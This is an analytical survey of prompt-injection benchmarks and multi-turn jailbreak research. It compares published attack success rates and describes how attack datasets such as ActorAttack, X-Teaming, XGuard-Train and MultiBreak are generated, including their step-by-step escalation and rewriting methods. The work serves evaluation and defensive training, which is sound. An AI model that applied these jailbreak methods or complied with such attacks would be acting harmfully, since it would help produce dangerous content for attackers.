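Anthropic now uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which grew out of a later public competition reported on by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). The group includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI models.

The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other work with tools. Attackers aim for harm that the user can't undo, such as stealing private data, deleting files or moving money. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, with duplicates removed. The attacks are fixed, so "within 15 attempts" means 15 tries from this set.

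Gray Swan plans to update the benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and newer models. This should keep it difficult for longer than ART, but two scores on "the Gray Swan benchmark" may then come from different attacks.

### Attacks over several rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which one language model attacks another over several rounds and can change its approach after seeing what the defender does. Of its 21 evaluation scenarios, 11 involve indirect injection and 6 involve leaks of private data.

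The baseline evaluation ran 50 battles in each scenario on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The attack success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios, between 22% and 48% in five, and below 20% in nine, including three where no attack succeeded. These ranges put the overall rate between 29% and 50%. The figures are for whole battles, so they don't show how much the later rounds contributed.

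A second round gives the attacker another try and information about why the first one failed. The formula for independent attempts accounts only for the extra try, so it can underestimate the success of an attacker who learns. It overestimates success when the attacker instead draws from a fixed collection of attacks and the scenarios differ in difficulty.

The results also depend on the software around the models. In March and April 2026, the benchmark's designers held a competition that received 21 attackers and 20 defenders, all running on gpt-oss-20b. Participants could change only the prompts and the surrounding program, so the differences between entries came from those.

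### Scores on the Gray Swan benchmark

These are the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Published by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 5.9% |
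| Muse Spark | Anthropic | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Anthropic | 1,130 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Anthropic | 1,130 | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% |

The Claude models in Anthropic's rows are comparable with one another because they faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts and no extra safeguards. Comparisons with other companies' models are a little less reliable because Anthropic tested those models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Such safeguards would tend to lower those models' ASRs, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing it directly because participants in the competition had attacked that model, which introduces the same selection bias as in the two-model example.

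Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% come from different sets of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses attacks from two rounds of the competition, and OpenAI ran Astra with its safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, with 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. The newer set may be harder, or the companies may have tested different versions of Sol. OpenAI says its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released.

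Sol was tested on both sets of attacks, so it still allows a rough comparison of Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was nearly a third of Sol's on the other. If Opus 5 and Astra were equally robust, switching from the first set to the second would have to raise Opus 5's rate about fourfold but Sol's by only a third. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra on this kind of test.

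Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that no attack on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, and that the ASR for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon was 0.7%. Google's figures are harder to compare because the article doesn't give the number of attempts. Argon did worse than Opus 5 if 0.7% is the rate for a single attempt, since Opus 5's single-attempt rate was 0.2%, but better if it is the rate within fifteen attempts.

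Carbon's zero also doesn't rule out some vulnerability. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so $p$ is roughly $3/n$. If Google had run each of 1,130 attacks once, the true rate could be as high as 0.27%, slightly above Opus 5's. The real limit would be higher, because attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

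Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, after the models in the table. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in both Astra and Sol and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different attack, so this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker against injection, but it is a reason to test each release rather than assume it is as resistant as its predecessor.

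### Other attackers and other rankings

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The share of GPT-Red's indirect-injection attacks that failed rose from 96.23% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% against GPT-6 Astra, so the ASR per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Astra's 0.21% is not comparable to Opus 5's 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark, because the attackers and scenarios differ and OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red. On Gray Swan's attacks, the attack success rate within fifteen attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 2.0% for Opus 5.

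The choice of attacker can reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's internal results for all three GPT-5.6 models. Luna had the lowest ASR at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three and Luna the least. The internal figures measure success in a single attempt and the Gray Swan figures measure success within fifteen, which may explain some of the reversal.

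People wrote the attacks in both Gray Swan benchmarks, and they may also miss many attacks that would work. OpenAI made its own copy of the indirect-injection competition and ran GPT-Red in it against GPT-5.1, an older model. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants had succeeded in 13%. A model can therefore do well against human-written attacks and still have weaknesses that an automated search would find.

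Anthropic's own tests use a different automated attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For coding, Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios with an earlier group of models, then attacked the newer ones. These were the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
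|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Probes are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For Mythos 5, they slightly lowered the share of attempts that succeeded, but attacks broke three more scenarios with probes than without. A scenario counts as broken after one success in 200 attempts, so a few lucky attempts can change the count. Small differences between models in that column are therefore unreliable.

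The fall from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may also exaggerate the improvement. If Shade practised on Opus 4.8, that model faced attacks written for it, while Opus 5 faced attacks written for other models.

Anthropic considers that these tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the scenarios and make many attempts. This is a good reason not to treat the scenario counts as predictions, but it is a weaker reason when a real attacker can buy the same product and practise in private.

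Attack success rates in computer use have fallen sharply within a year. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded on the first attempt without safeguards, and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th. The same model resisted every attack in a coding environment. Opus 5's computer-use rate after 200 attempts was 7%, though Anthropic may have changed the attacker between the two tests.

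Anthropic's browser test has 129 environments with attacks by professional red-teamers, people whose job is to attack systems in order to find their weaknesses. Each scenario allows ten attempts. The ranking of the three newest models was very different from the one on the Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model, with thinking | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Browser scenarios broken within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
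| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 11 of 129 (9%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 9 of 129 (7%) |

Mythos 5 was nearly the best model on one test and by far the worst of the three on the other. The results differ because a model's resistance depends on the kind of work it is doing and on who wrote the attacks, which a single score doesn't show.

All the browser figures above are for models without added safeguards. Anthropic's strongest protection, which it calls auto mode, combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against any of the three models, including Mythos 5. This result matters more to people who use the product than the scores without safeguards. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode. If they couldn't, the result shows only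 that auto mode stops attacks written for unprotected models, and attackers who knew about it might do better.

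## Whether multi-turn jailbreaks differ from repeated single prompts

Extra tries also help people who attack chat models. A jailbreak that takes five messages gives the attacker five chances to get a harmful answer, and the attacker can use each reply to decide what to change next. If conversations succeed more often than single prompts, the reason may be the conversation itself or just the extra tries.

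### What counts as a multi-turn jailbreak

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends at least two messages in one conversation, and the model, like the attacker, sees everything written so far. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ is the attacker's message and $H_{t-1}$ is everything both sides have written before it.

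If the attacker starts a new conversation for each prompt, $H_{t-1}$ is always empty, but the attacker can still learn from the replies. In PAIR, for example, a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, but the target model never sees the earlier attempts (*Not All Turns Matter*, 2026).

An attacker can also put a fake conversation inside one long prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking does this with a hundred or more invented exchanges in which a chatbot answers harmful questions. The target model wrote none of those answers, and the attacker gets no feedback until they send the whole prompt. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026), a survey of 45 attack methods, excludes such prompts from its definition of multi-turn jailbreaks.

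Some datasets contain conversations written in advance. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write all of the attacker's two to six messages before the target answers any.

| Method | Does the model see earlier messages? | Does the attacker learn from earlier replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt sent again in new conversations | No | No |
| Single prompt revised after each reply | No | Yes |
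| One prompt containing a fake conversation | Only invented ones | No |
| Conversation written in advance | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn jailbreak | Yes | Yes |

### The early evidence

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced a multi-turn jailbreak called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless general question and moves towards a harmful goal in small steps, often by asking the model to expand or change something in its last reply. The attacker therefore rarely has to state the goal.

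The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 as the attacker. When the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the conversation and tries another. Against GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded at least once in ten runs on 98% of 50 harmful tasks, compared with 86% for many-shot jailbreaking and 76% for PAIR. But a Crescendo run could last ten rounds, while a many-shot run was a single prompt, so Crescendo could send more queries in the same number of runs. Newer models resist Crescendo better. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of about 24% against GPT-5, though on different tasks and with a different judge.

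Russinovich and colleagues also tested whether the earlier messages mattered. They took a three-message conversation that ended with Llama 2 70B writing a paragraph containing a swear word, and estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the model's reply. The last request had a 99.9% chance of working after both earlier messages and a 17.3% chance without the first. When the last request named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's text, the chance fell below 1%. Each figure is for a single final request, so extra tries can't explain the differences. However, this is one mild example on an old model.

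The other early evidence came from human attackers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried in turn, with 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge then checked the successes.

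Li and colleagues ran six automated single-prompt attacks on the three defences they could test directly. They counted an automated success if any of the six worked, and the humans' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher. Against the fourth defence, humans succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its designers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Li and colleagues released the successful jailbreaks, including some from a separate biosecurity test, as 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. They removed the models' replies and some sensitive material.

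About 92% of the successful jailbreaks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. However, comparing these human conversations with single prompts from programs can't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the attackers also differed and the humans had unlimited queries within their 30 minutes. Some tactics, such as building a harmful request from a series of innocent-looking steps, need several turns, but others, such as disguising words with unusual characters, could fit in one message. Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and suggest a future test that limits human attackers to a single turn.

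### Two explanations and what they predict

According to the spread-intent explanation, models fail to detect a harmful aim when no single message reveals it. A harmless start may also make a later request look like a natural next step.

According to the repeated-tries explanation, a conversation mainly gives the attacker more queries and feedback, so an attacker who used the same number of queries to revise a single prompt would do about as well.

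Giving multi-turn and single-prompt attackers the same number of queries helps distinguish the two explanations. If multi-turn attacks work because they spread intent across messages, they should still succeed more often, and erasing or reordering the earlier messages should weaken them. If they work because the attacker gets more tries, the gap should mostly disappear, and the attacker should be able to drop most of the conversation after finding a final message that works. Tests so far suggest that both explanations are partly right.

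Many published comparisons can't distinguish the effect of a multi-turn conversation from the effect of extra attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% for single prompts and 86% for conversations of up to five turns, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. But with five independent attempts at 35% each, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Real attempts would probably succeed somewhat less often, because some requests are harder than others. The conversation may therefore have helped, but the gap between 35% and 86% isn't enough to show it.

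### Cisco's study of 15 models

The largest recent comparison has the same problem. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, each tried once. In the conversations, the attacker could adapt over several turns. There were 6,986 of these multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, and their success rate is the share of attacks, not conversations, that worked.

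The table gives results for eight of the models. The single-prompt figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media. The last column, which is not from Cisco, gives the number of independent tries needed to match the success rate seen in conversation, if each try were as likely to succeed as a single prompt.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Equivalent number of tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10 |
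| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 2 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | none |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | none |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | none |

The single-prompt and multi-turn attacks did not get the same number of tries. Ten tries per prompt could produce GPT-5.4's ninefold rise in attack success even if the model judges conversations as well as it judges single prompts. It would take more tries if some prompts are much harder than others.

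Two results are harder to explain by repeated tries. Turning on Grok's reasoning lowered the equivalent number of tries from five to two, although the attackers presumably had just as many turns. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped more against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts, perhaps because the model could consider where the conversation was heading.

The three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. More tries at the same attack can't lower an attacker's chance of success, so the multi-turn and single-turn attacks must have differed in more than the number of tries. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and the single prompts may have happened to suit the Amazon models' weaknesses.

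Cisco, which sells AI security products, says every model was tested with the same prompts and software. This makes it easier to compare the models with one another, but not to compare single prompts with conversations. Conley and Chang describe their study as "comparative rather than causal".

### Tests that keep the length the same

The *SoK* survey includes a fairer test. The researchers compared a direct request with two kinds of conversation of similar length. In one, the attacker repeated the request with minor rewording after each refusal. In the other, called foot-in-the-door, the attacker began with safe, related topics and gradually made them more sensitive. These were the success rates:

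| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request barely helped, while gradual escalation helped a great deal. This is good evidence that not just any extra attempts will work, but repeating a request is a weak baseline. An attacker using PAIR would change the whole approach after a refusal, not just a few words. The repeats also took place in one conversation, so the model's earlier refusals were in its context, which may have made it more likely to refuse again.

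The choice of judge may exaggerate the gap too. When Zhang and colleagues tested foot-in-the-door on GPT-4o, its success rate was 86.8% according to the attack's own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Many of the answers counted as successes may have been partial or harmless.

A second experiment in the survey, on seven old models, kept the number of turns the same and changed the earlier questions. Against Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the earlier questions became steadily more harmful, 48% when they came in random order and 46% when they all stayed mild. Against Vicuna 7B, mild questions and increasingly harmful ones both succeeded 96% of the time, but random order cut the rate to 24%. Against Mistral, increasingly harmful questions and random order both reached 100%. The earlier conversation therefore affects some models strongly, though not always in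 the same way.

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) tested the role of the conversation more directly by removing the history from a multi-turn attack on Llama 3 8B, which turned it into a series of single prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell by 25.5%, more than when any other part of the attack was removed. This supports the spread-intent explanation, but prompts designed to stand alone might have worked better than messages written for a conversation.

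There is also direct evidence that some multi-turn attacks depend on many tries. Zhang and colleagues compared five attacks under limits of 50 and ten interactions, with no restarts. Against GPT-5, X-Teaming, in which several language models plan and revise an attack, scored 56.6% with the higher limit and 31.8% with the lower one, so its high score partly reflects how long it could search. Crescendo scored about 24% with both limits.

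### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Whether a jailbreak works can depend on whether it is sent as a single prompt or over several messages, but neither format is always more dangerous. *M2S* (2025) turned multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which worked about as well as the conversations or better, even though putting the messages together might be expected to expose the attacker's aim. An earlier controlled test, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that the same content could succeed in one format and fail in the other, and that resistance to single prompts didn't guarantee resistance to conversations, or the reverse.

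Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how many messages an attack still needs once the attacker has found it. They removed the earliest messages, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. If the original attack reached a harmfulness score of $v_j$ at turn $j$, and its last $k$ messages alone reach $\tilde v_{j,k}$, the effective horizon is

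$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k : \tilde v_{j,k}\ge v_j-\epsilon\},$$

the smallest number of final messages that gets about as far as the whole conversation. The small allowance $\epsilon$ is the loss of score they accept.

Dividing the number of messages an attack needs by its original length gives 0.5 for a two-message attack if the last message is enough, and 1 if the attack needs both. An attack that works with the last message alone is a single-prompt jailbreak, even though a conversation produced it. The average for X-Teaming's successful two-message attacks was 0.73, which means that about 54% of them worked with the last message alone. For TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, the average was 0.68, or about 64%.

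Longer attacks usually needed more than their last message. Among 111 successful five-message attacks by X-Teaming, the average ratio was 0.51, or between two and three messages. The method may also underestimate how many messages an attack needs, because each length tested gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer, and the method records the shortest length that succeeds. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones, which is how a conversation would help under the repeated-tries explanation.

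Another test gave failed attacks five more turns. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of requests in its first five turns. Continuing from the end of the failed conversations raised this to 22.0%. Going back to the most promising point raised it to 25.1% with the full history up to that point, and to 33.9% with only the messages needed to reach it. A longer history can therefore hinder an attack rather than weaken the model's resistance. However, the last method had the advantage of extra queries, which it used to find out which messages to keep.

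## How multi-turn attack data is synthesised

Human red-teamers write strong multi-turn attacks, but they work slowly, and Li, Han and colleagues' 2024 collection contains only 537 conversations. Developers need thousands of examples to train a model against such attacks. Multi-turn jailbreaks also take many forms, which makes it difficult to collect enough training data by hand, according to *MTSA* (2025).

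Templates make it easy to produce more conversations. The RedQueen dataset combines 1,400 harmful requests with 40 conversation templates to make 56,000 conversations, but Song and colleagues point out that many of them look alike. Other researchers have language models plan and write each conversation.

### ActorAttack and SafeMTData

*Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ActorAttack, which hides a harmful aim behind a conversation about a person or thing connected with that aim. The method draws on Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which both people and objects influence events. A revised version of the paper, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2025), renames the method ActorBreaker.

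ActorAttack uses six types of actor: those that create something harmful, carry it out, spread it, receive it, make it easier or regulate it. For a type of crime, the actors might include a convicted offender, a documentary and a government agency. The attack has four steps:

1. A language model names specific actors and describes how each relates to the harmful goal.
2. It picks one actor and plans a series of subjects that leads from the actor to the goal.
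3. It writes up to five questions that follow the plan. It also writes the answers it expects, so that each question can build on an imagined reply.
4. The program puts the questions to the target model. If the target doesn't know the actor, the program switches to another one. If the target refuses, the program rewrites the question in milder words.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, with three actors per request. It succeeded on 84.5% of requests against GPT-4o and on an average of 81.2% across five models. The average fell to 72.7% when the program sent the questions as first written, without the fourth step's changes. The imagined replies were evidently close enough to the real ones for the questions to work, perhaps because models learn from similar web text. An attacker can therefore write such conversations once and use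 them on many models.

The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 44% with one type of actor to 80% with all six. Ren and colleagues conclude that each type exposes different weaknesses. But they drew three actors from each type, so the six-type test had 18 attacks per request and the one-type test had three. The extra attacks alone could explain the increase.

The training conversations in *SafeMTData* come from running the attack on 600 harmful instructions that didn't overlap with HarmBench. WizardLM-2, an open model, attacked a DeepSeek chat model, with a target of three successful conversations per instruction. A judge then found the first harmful reply in each conversation, which was replaced with a refusal. This produced 1,680 training conversations. The dataset's Hugging Face page lists about 2,280 rows because the release also includes attack prompts.

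### How X-Teaming runs an attack

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, set out to make the attacks more varied and more responsive to the target. Their system, released in April 2025, has four parts, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The planner, GPT-4o, writes 50 plans for each harmful goal in five batches of ten. It sees earlier plans so that it can avoid repeating them. Each plan describes who the attacker pretends to be, the situation, the general approach and what to ask in each phase. The system then picks ten plans at random.
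- The attacker, Qwen2.5-32B, writes each message from the current phase of the plan, the conversation so far and the scores.
- The verifier, GPT-4o, scores every reply from 1 to 5 and gives a reason. A refusal scores 1, a reply with some prohibited content scores 4, and a reply that fully meets the harmful goal scores 5.
- The prompt optimiser, also Qwen2.5-32B, uses a method called TextGrad. It writes a criticism of a message that did badly, based on the verifier's reason, and then rewrites the message to answer the criticism.

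What happens after each reply depends on its score:

1. If the score is 5, the conversation ends as a success.
2. If the score is at least as high as in the previous phase, the attacker moves to the next phase.
3. If the score has fallen, the optimiser rewrites the message and the attacker tries the same phase again. After four failed rewrites, the system keeps the best version and moves on.
4. If the plan runs out of phases, the planner adds more.
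5. After seven messages, counting rewrites, the conversation ends as a failure and the system can start another plan.

Here is an invented run of a plan with four phases:

| Message | Phase | Score | What the system does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Moves to phase 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Moves to phase 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Calls the optimiser, because the score fell |
| 4 | 3, rewritten | 3 | Moves to phase 4 |
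| 5 | 4 | 4 | Asks the planner for a fifth phase |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | Stops: the attack has succeeded |

The attacker's later messages build only on the best exchange from each phase, so the failed third message is dropped and the six-message run leaves a history of five exchanges. If messages 6 and 7 had both scored 4, the system would have recorded a failure, even though three of the replies contained prohibited material.

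### How much the extra tries helped

These are the success rates on HarmBench that Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025:

| Target model | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 67.9% (larger budget) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not reported | 96.2% (larger budget) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.1% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5% | 84.9% |
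| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on SafeMTData | 21.4% | 91.8% |

All of these models are now old, and newer ones resist attacks better. In the later tests, which used different budgets, X-Teaming reached 56.6% against GPT-5 and 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

X-Teaming could also send more messages per goal than ActorAttack. Its limit was 70 (ten plans of seven messages), while ActorAttack's was 15, plus rewrites. Against the Claude models, X-Teaming's limit was 500 (50 plans of ten messages). Even so, its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was barely higher than the one it was compared with for ActorAttack, and lower than the 78.5% given in the revised ActorAttack paper.

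With a single attempt per goal, X-Teaming still did better than ActorAttack on GPT-4.1 mini. Song and colleagues measured success rates of 49.9% and 38.0%, using their own harmful requests and a different judge. X-Teaming's method therefore seems to help on some models, but much of its near-perfect success rate comes from repeated attempts.

Rahman and colleagues also varied the budget directly. The target was the Llama 3 8B model that they had trained on SafeMTData.

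| What they varied | What they kept fixed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | 10 plans, no optimiser | 19.5% with 2, 92.7% with 8, 87.8% with 10 |
| Number of plans | 7 messages, no optimiser | 70.7% with 10, 97.6% with 40 or 50 |
| Optimiser rewrites | 10 plans, 7 messages | 70.7% with none, 92.7% with 1, 97.6% with 2, 90.2% with 3 or 4 |

The jump in success rate from two messages to eight shows that X-Teaming needs more than two messages to carry out its plans, but not that a good two-message attack would fail. X-Teaming's plans approach the harmful request over several phases, so a two-message limit probably ends many of them before the attacker has asked for anything harmful.

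Rahman and colleagues take the rise from ten plans to forty as a sign that success requires enough different strategies. Repeated tries would produce much the same result. If ten plans break 70.7% of the goals, and each further ten had the same independent chance, forty would break

$$1-(1-0.707)^4 \approx 99\%.$$

The measured rate was 97.6%, so the later plans may have added nothing beyond further chances.

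Small differences in these tests mean little. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 harmful goals, so each goal would account for 2.4 percentage points. The drop in success rate from eight messages to ten would then be a difference of two goals, which is weak support for Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that long conversations dilute the context. Repeated runs also vary. With ten plans, seven messages and up to four rewrites, the success rate was 90.2% in one test and 95.1% in another. Allowing an eighth message raised the rate from 70.7% to 92.7%, which seems too large an effect for one message if the other settings were the same.

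### XGuard-Train and the attacks it leaves out

Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to make XGuard-Train, a training set about 18 times the size of SafeMTData. They sampled 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 risk categories from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful prompts, and had the planner write two to five plans for each. The attacker then carried out the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

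When an attack succeeded, a language model replaced the harmful answer with a refusal. The model received the conversation, the harmful goal and the original answer, and its refusal had to fit the conversation and explain why the last request was unsafe. The finished dataset has 30,695 conversations averaging 5.1 turns.

Rahman and colleagues describe the set as complete pairs of attacks and refusals, which implies that they left out the failed attacks. This is reasonable, since an attack that a model already refuses may teach it little. But an attack that all three models resisted might still work on the model a developer wants to train, and it would be missing from the data.

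The filter also changes the mix of subjects. X-Teaming succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on every cybercrime request in HarmBench but on only 70% of the misinformation requests. Given equal numbers of both, the filter would keep more cybercrime requests.

Failed attacks could also have shown a model how far a conversation can go and remain acceptable. X-Teaming's attackers often claim to be journalists, students or other people with a legitimate reason to ask. If every such conversation in the data ends in a refusal, a model may learn to refuse because of who users say they are rather than what they request, so developers mix ordinary conversations into the training data.

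The position of the refusal also matters. SafeMTData places the refusal at the first harmful reply. XGuard-Train's instructions for writing refusals cover only the answer to the last message, so an earlier reply that scored 4 may remain in the conversation. A model trained on every reply could then learn to give partly harmful answers before it refuses.

### How MultiBreak trains its own attackers

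Song and colleagues built MultiBreak, released in May 2026, as a benchmark, although other researchers could also train on it. Its attack generators learn from their own successful attacks. They write the conversations in advance, so they don't have to respond to each target.

Song and colleagues first gathered harmful requests, which they call intents, from existing datasets. After removing near-duplicates and requests that weren't clearly harmful, they had 3,010 intents and 2,201 multi-turn attacks. They fine-tuned three small open models on these attacks. Prompting a model to write attacks worked badly because safety-trained models often refused or wandered from the intent. With Mistral 7B, the success rate was 2% with prompting and 25% with fine-tuning.

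The generators then went through repeated rounds of active learning, a method in which a program chooses the examples most useful for the next round of training. In each round, they wrote conversations of two to six messages for the intents that had not yet produced a success. Four open models answered them, and judges labelled the answers. For a conversation $x$, with $m$ target models and $k$ judges, the score is

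$$\text{ASR}(x)=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{k}h_{ab}(x),$$

where $h_{ab}(x)$ is 1 if judge $b$ calls model $a$'s answer harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The program accepted a conversation if this score was at least 0.75 and the text stayed close enough in meaning to the original intent.

It sent a conversation for rewriting if the score was lower but the results disagreed enough, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at least 0.2. For yes-or-no results,

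$$\sigma=\sqrt{\text{ASR}(x)\,(1-\text{ASR}(x))}.$$

The standard deviation adds no information to the score. With four models and two judges, even one success in eight gives a $\sigma$ of 0.33, so in practice the rule selects any faithful conversation that worked at least once but not often enough. Another model rewrote these conversations to be more specific and persuasive. It was not shown the original intent, because seeing it might have made the model refuse. The program discarded the rest of the conversations.

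Accepted conversations were added to the training data and their intents were removed from the pool, which shifted generation towards intents that did not yet have an accepted conversation. The final benchmark has 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 intents.

### What MultiBreak found about newer models

Each figure below is the success rate with one attempt per conversation. Song and colleagues made a separate set of 880 conversations for the last two models, using gpt-oss-20b as the only target during the search.

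| Target model | Judge: Llama Guard | Judge: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 32.4% | 54.9% |

Attacks from small open generators can therefore work on much stronger models, including GPT-5, though OpenAI has since released several newer ones. How much more often the new attacks succeed than those in older datasets depends on the judge. With Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge, the human-written conversations from Li, Han and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5 in 8.7% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the new set. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, CoSafe, an older synthetic set, reached 51.9%, only three points below the new set.

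MultiBreak's high success rates also reflect its filter, which selected conversations that had already succeeded. Song and colleagues tried their generators on 50 new intents unlike the earlier ones. Without the filter, two-to-six-message attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 20.8% of the time, compared with more than 60% for the finished benchmark. The new intents may have been harder, but the gap suggests that filtering accounts for much of MultiBreak's success rate. Filtering also makes the comparison with X-Teaming on GPT-4.1 mini unfair. MultiBreak scored 71.0% and X-Teaming 49.9%, but MultiBreak's conversations had already succeeded against other models, while X-Teaming's were first attempts.

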